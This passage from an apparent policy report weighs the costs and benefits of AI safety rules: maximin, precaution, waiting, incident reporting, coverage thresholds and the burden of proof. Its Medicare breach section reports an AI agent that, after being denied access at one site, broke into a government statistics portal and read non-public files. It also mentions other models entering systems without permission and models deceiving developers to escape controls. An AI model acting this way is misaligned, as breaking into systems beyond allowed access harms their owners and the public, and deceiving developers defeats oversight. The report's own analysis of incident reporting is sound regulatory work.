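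Removing the worst case can be very expensive. A society that faced many potential catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything on preventing a few of them and have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. Removing the worst case can also remove the best one, and Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst scenarios for AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. Precautions can create uncertain risks of their own. If a ban in one country moved AI development to another with no safety rules, the ban's worst outcome might be a disaster too, and maximin would then give no basis for choosing between the options.

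Another reason for caution about maximin is that its advocates once treated nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

Tokson argues for maximin in AI policy. When a new technology brings a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he would choose the policy with the best worst case, which he takes to be regulation. He was answering the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, who argued that extinction estimates are too speculative to justify restrictions. Tokson replies that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, and that waiting for precise numbers could mean acting too late.

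Tokson's point about waiting for precision is persuasive, but maximin doesn't support the modest rules he has in mind, because a rule that only reduces the risk fails in the table above. He also says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share in the 2023 survey was between 37.8% and 51.4%, so only the top of that range is a majority. Tokson also accepts that regulation would be unjustified if its uncertain costs probably outweighed the uncertain harms it prevents, which is a benefit-cost test and not maximin.

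A variant that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 suits his argument better. The decision-maker sets a range of plausible probabilities and picks the option with the best expected result at the least favourable probability. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, the least favourable probability is 5%. The expected result is $45 billion with no rule, $45.5 billion with the imperfect mandate and zero with the ban, so the mandate is the best option. If the top of the range were 2%, having no rule would be slightly better. Officials still have to defend the upper limit, but they don't have to choose a single probability.

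### Weak and strong precaution

People often appeal to the precautionary principle in such debates, but its versions require very different things. The weak version, described earlier, lets officials act before the science is certain, and it is fully compatible with a benefit-cost test. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, for instance, refers to "cost-effective measures".

The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. No test can show that an AI model is safe. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous and a test catches 90% of them with no false alarms. A model that passes still has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of being dangerous. A regulator who insists on proof of safety must block it, and one who accepts that risk has started to weigh risks against benefits. Sunstein has long objected that the strong version also forbids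 the regulation itself, since nobody can show that blocking a useful technology is safe.

A testing mandate is somewhere in between. Like the strong version, it makes the developer produce evidence before release, but it lets the regulator decide how much is enough.

### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason to fear that expected values can't handle catastrophes. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss can be infinite even when every particular disaster is unlikely, if the probability of disasters falls too slowly as they get worse.

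Under the earlier formula for losses, with a relative risk aversion of 2, losing 90% of a year's consumption is as bad as losing nine years' worth of ordinary dollars, and losing 99% is as bad as losing 99 years' worth. Suppose the first loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the second 1 in 10,000, and a 99.9% loss 1 in 100,000. Each adds about 1% of a year's consumption to the expected loss. If the chance keeps falling tenfold at each step, every later step adds about 1% too, so the sum never stops growing. If the chance fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the total would be about 1% of a year's consumption and the calculation would work normally.

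A distribution has a "fat tail" if the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we have little data, because we are then unsure how widely outcomes can vary as well as which outcome will occur. He was writing about climate change, but his argument applies at least as well to AI.

William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are strongly averse to risk, and society cannot learn and act in time. He also objected to the assumption that losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. It would imply that people give up almost everything to avoid even the tiniest chance of ruin, such as an asteroid strike, which they don't do.

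Weitzman accepted that the loss must have some limit, but worried that the answer would depend heavily on where analysts put it. The value of a statistical life provides one limit, because extinction can't cost Americans more than the $3,400 trillion in the previous section, apart from what they would lose in future generations. With that limit, p matters again. AI experts disagree most about the remaining condition, whether society could learn and act in time. Society could correct its course during a disaster that builds up over decades, but might not be able to in the 18 months of the AI Futures Project's scenario.

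### The value of waiting

Waiting is attractive when a decision can't be undone, because uncertainty may shrink with time. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should hold back somewhat on developing wilderness, because keeping the land wild makes it possible to use what people learn later.

The same reasoning applies to a developer considering publishing a model's weights, which it can't take back. Suppose publication would bring $10 billion in benefits, with a 10% chance of also causing $60 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $4 billion on average. Waiting a year would lose $1 billion of the benefits. If the year revealed for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer would publish only if it were safe, and waiting would be worth $8.1 billion on average.

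If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would be worth only $3 billion. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if there is at least a one in five chance that a year would expose a dangerous model. Arrow and Fisher's argument does not support a pause without research or testing.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich pointed out in 2000 that people who expect to know more soon can also expect to handle a danger better, which may be a reason to take more risk today. In their model, harm accumulates gradually as people consume a risky product. With the standard kind of utility function and no irreversibility, they found that the prospect of better information calls for more caution now only if relative risk aversion is below 1. At the common value of 2, it calls for less caution. Irreversibility favours caution, so the case for waiting depends on harm being hard to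 undo as well as on uncertainty.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and add others as confidence grows.

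In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance of a disaster in the first year is therefore about 1%. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 8.4%, and after 40 years to 3.3%. In the example, half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't give it up, and damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

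If growth rises to 3.8% instead, adoption should take almost 60 years, because more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to others. Taxes could correct this if the government knew the damage in each sector. A simpler policy is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. For AI, that would mean keeping a new system out of power grids for some years while letting people use it to draft letters. This resembles the trial with limited users, but it restricts how the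 system is used instead of who uses it.

The 40- and 60-year figures should not guide policy directly. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% figure by doubling a survey estimate of extinction risk, so the model's results are open to the same doubts as surveys. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed regardless of how much it uses the technology, which makes waiting look better than it is if people discover dangers mainly through use. It leaves out safeguards too, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

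### What waiting costs

Some of the losses from waiting are irreversible too, including the deaths that a delayed medical model would have prevented. In the published-weights example, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the delay forfeits less than about $5.6 billion of the $10 billion in benefits. Delaying a tool for office work would probably meet that condition, but delaying a cure for a common fatal disease might not.

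Waiting may not remove the danger either. Gan separates the risk of building a stronger model from the risk of using the current one. During a pause, the first risk stops but the second continues every month. Slower development can therefore add risk unless the extra time produces better safeguards.

Rivals also limit how long anyone can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competitor would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped improving its models. A 50% chance that someone else would immediately publish an equivalent model would cut the advantage of waiting in the example from $4.1 billion to about $2 billion.

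Opponents of a mandate can use the same argument to ask the government to wait for better evidence before it regulates. In Circular A-4, OMB lists deferring a decision as an option when data are lacking, but warns that delay also has costs. Which kind of waiting should take priority depends on which mistake is harder to reverse. A legislature can repeal a testing mandate or give it an expiry date, though companies and officials who have built their work around it may resist. Nobody can recall published model weights or a released pathogen. A mandate can also produce the missing evidence, if the tests measure real dangers and the regulator can see the results.

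## Justifying mandatory incident reporting

The benefit of mandatory incident reporting is harder to estimate than that of mandatory testing. A test can stop a dangerous model before release, whereas a report prevents harm only if somebody reads it, recognises the danger and acts on it. But reporting costs far less than testing and does not delay models.

### From incident to avoided harm

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explained how reports prevent harm when it proposed a reporting rule for critical infrastructure in 2024. When a company reports that attackers used a previously unknown software flaw, CISA alerts the software's maker, which can start on a patch, and warns other users, who can protect themselves before the attackers reach them. Organisations already breached find the attackers sooner and lose less.

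AI incident reports would have to pass through similar steps, and could fail at each one. The shares in the table are invented.

| Step | How it fails | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices the incident | Nobody reviews the logs | 50% |
| The developer reports it | The law doesn't cover it, or the company fears a lawsuit | 60% |
| Officials see the pattern | Trivial reports bury the important ones | 30% |
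| Officials issue a warning or rule in time | The details are secret, or rulemaking takes years | 50% |
| Other developers act, and the harm doesn't happen | They ignore the warning, or the fix doesn't work | 50% |

Multiplying the shares gives an e of 2.25%. Suppose 15 developers each file 20 reports a year, and each report takes 100 hours of work at $148 an hour. Filing costs $4.4 million a year, and an office to read the reports costs another $15.6 million, for a total of $20 million. At that cost, the reporting mandate breaks even when the probability of a $100 billion disaster is 0.89% a year. The testing mandate removes nearly nine times as much of the risk, but it costs $500 million, so its break-even probability is higher, at 2.5%.

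Reports help only with disasters that give some warning. If half of the risk comes from disasters with no earlier incidents, the break-even probability doubles to 1.8%.

In the table, perfect compliance with the duty to report would raise the benefit by two thirds, but if analysts spotted 60% of the patterns instead of 30%, it would double. This suggests spending money on better analysis rather than on raising compliance.

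Some evidence supports the last step. CISA cites a finding by the security firm Bitsight that organisations are nearly five times as likely to fix a flaw quickly when a CISA alert covers it. Part of the difference is probably selection, because CISA warns about flaws that people would hurry to fix anyway.

### What near misses show about p

Reports can also improve the estimate of p, the yearly probability of a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is 26%. Ten years without one therefore rule out only values of p above 26% at 95% confidence. Ruling out everything above 2.5% would take 118 such years.

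Precursors, meaning incidents that could become a catastrophe if more went wrong, are more common than catastrophes, so analysts can count them. Suppose developers report 50 precursors a year. If analysts assume that one in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, the estimated chance of a catastrophe is 50/1,000, or 5% a year, which is enough to justify the $500 million mandate.

The count is more reliable than the ratio, which is an assumption and can change the answer completely. Allowing for chance, 50 reports in a year are consistent with a long-run average of about 37 to 66, which would put p between 3.7% and 6.6%.

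| Assumed share of precursors that become a catastrophe | Yearly probability | Is the $500 million mandate worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.5% | Breaks even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | No |

Counting precursors for longer barely helps. After ten years with 500 precursors and no catastrophe, analysts could rule out only ratios above about 1 catastrophe per 170 precursors. At 50 precursors a year, that ratio implies a 26% yearly probability of catastrophe, the same upper limit analysts could infer from ten years without a catastrophe if nobody had reported any precursors.

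Better evidence about the ratio has to come from the details of each incident. Analysts at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, use a model of the plant to estimate how likely an event was to end in damage to the reactor core, and they count it as a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million. An AI regulator could similarly ask which safeguards were left to keep an incident from becoming a catastrophe. If there were three and each fails 10% of the time, the ratio is 1 in 1,000. If each fails 20% of the time, it is 1 in 125, and 50 such precursors a year imply a p of 33%. However, nobody has a model of AI safeguards as well tested as the models of reactors, and safeguards with a common weakness can fail together.

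Small incidents can also have different causes from large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, falling injury rates had reassured managers, but those rates measured slips and cuts better than explosion risk.

Trends can be estimated without knowing the ratio, as long as it stays constant. If precursors per million agent runs fall by half, so does the estimated danger per run. But reporting habits must also stay constant, and a new mandate changes them. If reports double in the mandate's first year because companies have started to file them, p has not doubled.

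Even a slightly better estimate of p can be worth paying for. Suppose officials think p is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%. The average is 2.75%, so they adopt the $500 million testing mandate for an expected gain of $50 million a year. If they knew the true figure, they would adopt the mandate only at 5%, where it gains $500 million, and their expected gain would be $250 million. Knowing p is therefore worth $200 million a year. Incident reports with only a one in ten chance of revealing p would be worth $20 million a year, even if they never prevented an accident directly.

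### How regulators have argued for reporting

CISA's proposal would make critical infrastructure companies report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It would cover 316,244 organisations, and CISA expected them to file 210,525 reports over the period it analysed, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*. The estimated cost was $244.6 million a year, with a range of $225 million to $415 million.

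Filing reports makes up very little of the cost of CISA's rule. CISA estimates that companies would spend about $1.06 billion over the period learning what the rule requires and $79 million on reporting, or about $380 a report. The government would spend $116 million a year receiving and analysing the reports, or about $4,400 each. An AI rule for 15 large developers would avoid most of the cost of companies learning the requirements, but not the government's cost of handling reports.

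CISA described the benefits only in words. It considered a break-even analysis, then asked the public for the numbers it lacked, including how many substantial incidents happen each year and how much early notification would help. It suggested a loss of $52 million per incident, the 95th percentile in a set of 1,893 past events. Dividing the rule's yearly cost by this loss, or by others CISA mentions, gives the number of incidents the rule would have to prevent each year to break even.

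| Loss per incident | What the figure represents | Incidents to prevent per year |
|---|---|---|
| $266,000 | Typical event (geometric mean) | 920 |
| $25 million | Average event | 10 |
| $52 million | 95th percentile | 5 |
| $82 million | Median business interruption in a study of extreme losses | 3 |

The five-incident threshold assumes that the average reportable incident costs $52 million, which is almost certainly too high. CISA expected about 26,000 reports a year once reporting began. At $52 million each, the incidents would cost almost $1.4 trillion a year, while the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* cites an estimate of just over $450 billion for all US cybercrime in 2024. Even if half of the reports were follow-ups, the total would be far too high. The rule would probably have to prevent dozens of incidents a year, which still seems achievable.

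CISA also rejected cheaper versions without estimating the benefits that would be lost. Requiring companies to keep records for six months instead of two years would save $18 million a year. At $52 million an incident, the longer period is worth its cost if it helps prevent one more incident every three years, and specialists could at least have debated whether it would.

Congress ordered CISA's cyber incident reporting rule in 2022, but it is still not in force. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Some of the delay comes from complaints that the rule overlaps with existing requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *US*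 (2026) notes that the draft covers 72,000 defence contractors that already report incidents to the Defense Department. For those companies, the rule's only benefit is what CISA learns beyond the existing reports.

The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to require quarterly reports from AI developers, arguing that the government needed to know whether advanced models were reliable enough for defence companies to use and whether enemies could misuse them (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have reported training runs above 10^26 computing operations and answered questions about security and safety test results. The reports would have revealed dangerous abilities before an accident, but the proposal did not require companies to report accidents.

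The department gave no estimate of the benefits. Even at $12 million a year, the cost implied by the highest industry guess, the rule would have broken even if it lowered the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by about 1 in 8,000. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, objected that quarterly reports would burden the department as well as companies, because officials would have to review so much so quickly. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025, which halted the rulemaking.

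The third example has produced actual reports. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* explains that the order applies if the technology was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without this 30-second window, a company could avoid reporting a crash whenever the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

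NHTSA justifies mandatory crash reporting as a way to find defects. In a filing on OMB.report, it says that crash data may show common patterns or systematic problems with particular vehicles. NHTSA submitted the filing for approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an estimate of the reporting burden but not a dollar value for the benefits. A 2025 amendment reduced that burden and focused the requirement on the crashes most relevant to safety.

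NHTSA's crash reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, and the agency planned to replace it with a permanent rule. In May it asked OMB to reinstate the data collection for three years, according to its notice. Agencies can't penalise people for ignoring a data request that lacks valid OMB approval, so a lapse in approval can suspend a mandate even if nobody decided to repeal it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports keeping the reports mandatory.

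In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Members of Congress then introduced a bill that would set performance standards. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is also developing new safety requirements. A duty to report only crashes would miss cases where a driverless car blocks an ambulance without crashing.

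### What AI developers must report

Legislators have mostly written AI reporting duties without a published benefit-cost analysis. The duties differ in both deadline and scope.

| Law or bill | What developers must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
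| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Duty since August 2025 (the Act says "without undue delay", and the deadlines come from the voluntary code) |
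| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days | Bill in the US House since June 2026 |

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the House bill would let the Commerce Department decide which models and incidents are covered. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a longer discussion draft that would also make large developers report critical safety incidents. The draft would override state laws on developing the most advanced models, so only its improvements on those laws would count as benefits.

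The laws cover near misses unevenly. In California, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls is reportable even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. So California's law will produce few reports of the precursors that analysts need to estimate p. The House bill could produce many more, depending on the thresholds the Commerce Department sets.

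### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent research medical spending as an internal test. One Australian agency's site denied the agent access to non-public data, and it then broke into another agency's statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information.

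Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened on 19 June (all dates are in Australian time). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days later.

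Of the 92 days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told anyone in the government, and the last nine inside the government. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29-day delay. The table assumes that the deadline ran from 12 August and that the law covered the incident.

| Deadline | Notice due | Days earlier than the actual notice |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
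| 7 days | 19 August | 22 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

California's law probably would not have applied, because nobody was hurt and the agent evaded the portal's defences rather than its developer's. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported to an office in California. A mandate meant to protect victims must also require developers to notify them, or require the regulator to pass on the warning.

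The value of those days depends on how many other people face the same danger. Suppose there was a 0.1% chance each day that a criminal would find the flaw and do $20 million of damage. Each day of delay would have cost an expected $20,000, and a seven-day deadline would have saved about $440,000. If 1,000 other websites had the same flaw, the delay would have cost $20 million a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said three other Australian systems might have been affected, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

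According to the same report, an OpenAI model also entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Google acknowledged in September that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. An office that had received prompt reports of the first cases might have warned the owners of other websites over the summer. But OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare breach until August, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery could not have produced a warning in June.

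Under every deadline in the earlier table, a developer that never reviews its agents' activity discovers nothing and owes no reports. OpenAI found the breach because it looked, and it received more criticism than if it had not. Requiring developers to monitor their agents and review the logs regularly might be worth more than cutting a deadline from seven days to three.

Faster reports are also less accurate. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. CISA's draft addresses this by requiring a first report once a company reasonably believes an incident has happened, followed by updates. When the deadline starts can matter more than how many hours it allows. CISA notes that confirming an incident can take days or weeks, so a 24-hour deadline that starts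 at confirmation may be slower than a 72-hour deadline that starts at reasonable belief.

The recipients also have to be ready. OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox for security tips, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable, and a designated contact would have avoided it. But Services Australia has also been slow to report its own breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years, 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of them.

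### Too many reports or too few

A broad definition of an incident can produce more reports than officials can read. If a developer's agents misbehave in one run in a million, a billion runs produce 1,000 incidents. CISA's figures imply that the government would spend $4.4 million reading those reports, most of which would probably be trivial. If ten of the 1,000 mattered and officials could investigate only 100 chosen at random, they would find one of the ten on average. A better design would require fast individual reports of serious incidents and periodic totals for minor ones, along with the number of runs so analysts can calculate rates.

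Reporting can be expensive for the company. Australia, for example, set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Suppose a developer expects investigations and lost customers to cost it $20 million if it reports an incident. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent even if it was certain to pay the fine, unless it expected the incident to come out anyway, for instance through an employee, and cost more as a result.

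Higher penalties and safer reporting would both help. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The 2022 cyber law keeps reports out of court evidence and exempts them from public-records requests, but lets CISA subpoena companies that don't report. Such protection should cover only the report, because excusing the underlying negligence would give developers less reason to prevent incidents, and e could fall.

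Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to share details, but it keeps other developers from learning from the incidents. Regulators usually compromise by publishing anonymous summaries. CISA must do so every quarter, and California must publish one every year from 2027. Anonymity works better for 316,000 organisations than for 15 AI developers, whose rivals could often guess which company an unusual incident involved. Regulators could instead quickly publish the method and the remedy, such as how an agent got past a website's access controls. They could withhold the company's name and the details that would help an attacker until the owners of vulnerable systems have fixed them.

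## Where laws set the line, and who must prove what

The drafters of an AI safety law must decide which developers it covers and what happens to a model when nobody can show whether it is dangerous. Both decisions trade costs against benefits, even if the drafters never calculate either.

### Which models are worth testing?

In the earlier example of ten releases a year, the testing mandate cost $526 million, or about $53 million per release. If testing removes a fifth of a model's expected harm, it is worth that cost only when the expected harm is above $263 million, equivalent to a 1 in 380 chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the tests don't delay or block any releases, the cost falls to $3.6 million per release and the threshold to $18 million, or a 1 in 5,600 chance. Cheaper requirements should therefore cover many more models.

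Nobody knows a model's expected harm before testing it, so legislators use stand-ins they can measure, mainly the computing power used to train the model and the developer's revenue.

| Law or proposal | Computing power used in training | Money | Harm that counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
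| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | No limit | No figure |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Over 10^25 operations | Or over $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending | Severe biological, cybersecurity or autonomy risks |

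The California limits come from AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The two New York versions are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and *S. 8828*. The last row relies on a secondary account, The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*.

California's SB 53 has two levels of duties. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments at each release. The lighter duties reach more companies, which fits the arithmetic above. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. Neither California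 nor New York prescribes particular tests.

A revenue threshold is harder to justify than a computing threshold. Society bears the cost of a test whichever company pays for it, and a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. The better argument for a revenue threshold is that the expense might make small companies give up. A $2.35 million evaluation and $815,500 of paperwork come to 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but almost a third for one that earns $10 million. However, an exempt company could publish the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody could then recall them. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation. Anthropic's alternative threshold, based on research spending, would at least cover companies that spend heavily before they earn much.

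Computing limits also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. A fixed limit will then miss models as capable as those its drafters meant to cover. Missing them isn't always a mistake, because one more model with a dangerous ability adds less harm when many others already have it.

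Developers can also get around the limit through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. New York's 2025 text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the 2026 text has no such clause. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March brought the act closer to California's and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A common standard saves developers the cost of two compliance systems, but copying a threshold doesn't show that it is right.

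In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act uses the same $500 million figure. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that companies above that figure would face outside audits twice a year.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

If SB 53's two limits describe equally bad events, each death counts for $20 million, twice the usual value of a statistical life (VSL), so the law in effect weights deaths twice as heavily as property damage. New York's 2025 text set its limits at 100 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $10 million per death, the same as the VSL. The 2026 amendments doubled that implied value, apparently to match California. Both states probably just chose round numbers.

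The casualty and property limits look even less consistent for injuries, which the laws count the same as deaths. US transport officials value a serious injury at about a tenth of a death, so 51 serious injuries come to roughly $50 million, a twentieth of the property limit.

The laws don't add deaths and property damage together, so an incident can meet a limit even though it does less total harm than one that meets neither. At the usual value of a statistical life, $10 million, an incident that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would do $1.35 billion of damage and meet neither limit. An incident that killed 51 people and destroyed no property would do $510 million of damage and meet the limit for deaths. A single limit in dollars would solve this, but few legislators want to put a dollar value on a life in a statute.

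The harm must also come from a single incident. If an AI agent stole $1,000 from each of five million people, the losses would total $5 billion, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident.

These definitions set a minimum for D, the damage of a disaster, but barely address its probability. SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm and lets each developer set the thresholds in its own plan. Two companies could both comply even if one set its threshold for unacceptable risk at a 1 in 100 chance and the other at 1 in 10,000.

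### Limits based on expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum for these company thresholds. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy on cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's policy lists abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

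For each kind of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and do $4 million of damage each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, or another $12 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online. They adjust this figure for how the developer releases the model.

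| Who can use the model | Extra expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with the $1 billion in the state laws. To get below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The best part of the proposal is that the limit would depend on who can use a model. A limit on computing power treats downloadable weights the same as a model on a company's own servers.

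The dollar figures are much weaker. Anterola and colleagues describe most of the inputs as their own assumptions, and all the figures rest on a $500 billion estimate of yearly cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $1 billion limit in SB 53 is for a single incident, whereas their totals cover a whole year and consist mostly of everyday crimes such as phishing. Even a model that never completed their reference test, a simulated attack on a company network, would have an expected harm of $49.9 billion, about fifty times the SB 53 limit, so regulators can't use that limit to identify unusually dangerous models.

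The proposal also leaves out the benefits of models. A model that caused $2 billion of expected harm and brought its users $50 billion of benefits would exceed the limit, although it would easily pass a benefit-cost test. Cutting the estimated harm from everyday crime by up to 75%, to allow for defenders who also use AI, still left $30.7 billion.

Their trigger for stronger safeguards applies when a model completes the simulated 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget, and it doesn't use the dollar figures. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, though Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten in a later evaluation. To guard against a lucky result, the rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But a single success in any number of attempts meets that requirement, so it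 doesn't guard against luck. If the lower end had to be above 5%, a model would need three successes in ten attempts.

The method produces no number for biological attacks, because there are too few comparable attacks on record to estimate a baseline and no validated test covers every step from planning to release. This gap is serious because an engineered pandemic is one of the disasters with the largest D.

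### Who has to prove what

Tests will often leave a regulator unsure whether a model is dangerous. The burden of proof then determines whether the model is released, much as the cutoff does in the error-cost model. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, the regulator blocks it in such cases, which means blocking some safe models (false alarms). Putting the burden on the government instead means releasing some dangerous ones (misses).

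Suppose, as before, that a dangerous model has a one in four chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and that permanently blocking a safe model costs $1.2 billion. Blocking is then worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5%. A court that required the government to show that danger was more likely than not would allow the release of a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous. The expected damage from that release is $10 billion, while the release is worth $1.2 billion if the model is safe.

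If the government holds the model for only a month, at a cost of $25 million, and the developer can make it safe in that time, the hold is worthwhile at a probability of just 0.1%. A sensible law would therefore require little evidence for a short pause and much more for a ban, but current proposals mostly apply one standard to both.

| Measure | What happens if nobody proves anything | Error it tolerates | Status |
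|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | The developer releases the model | Misses | In force, but voluntary |
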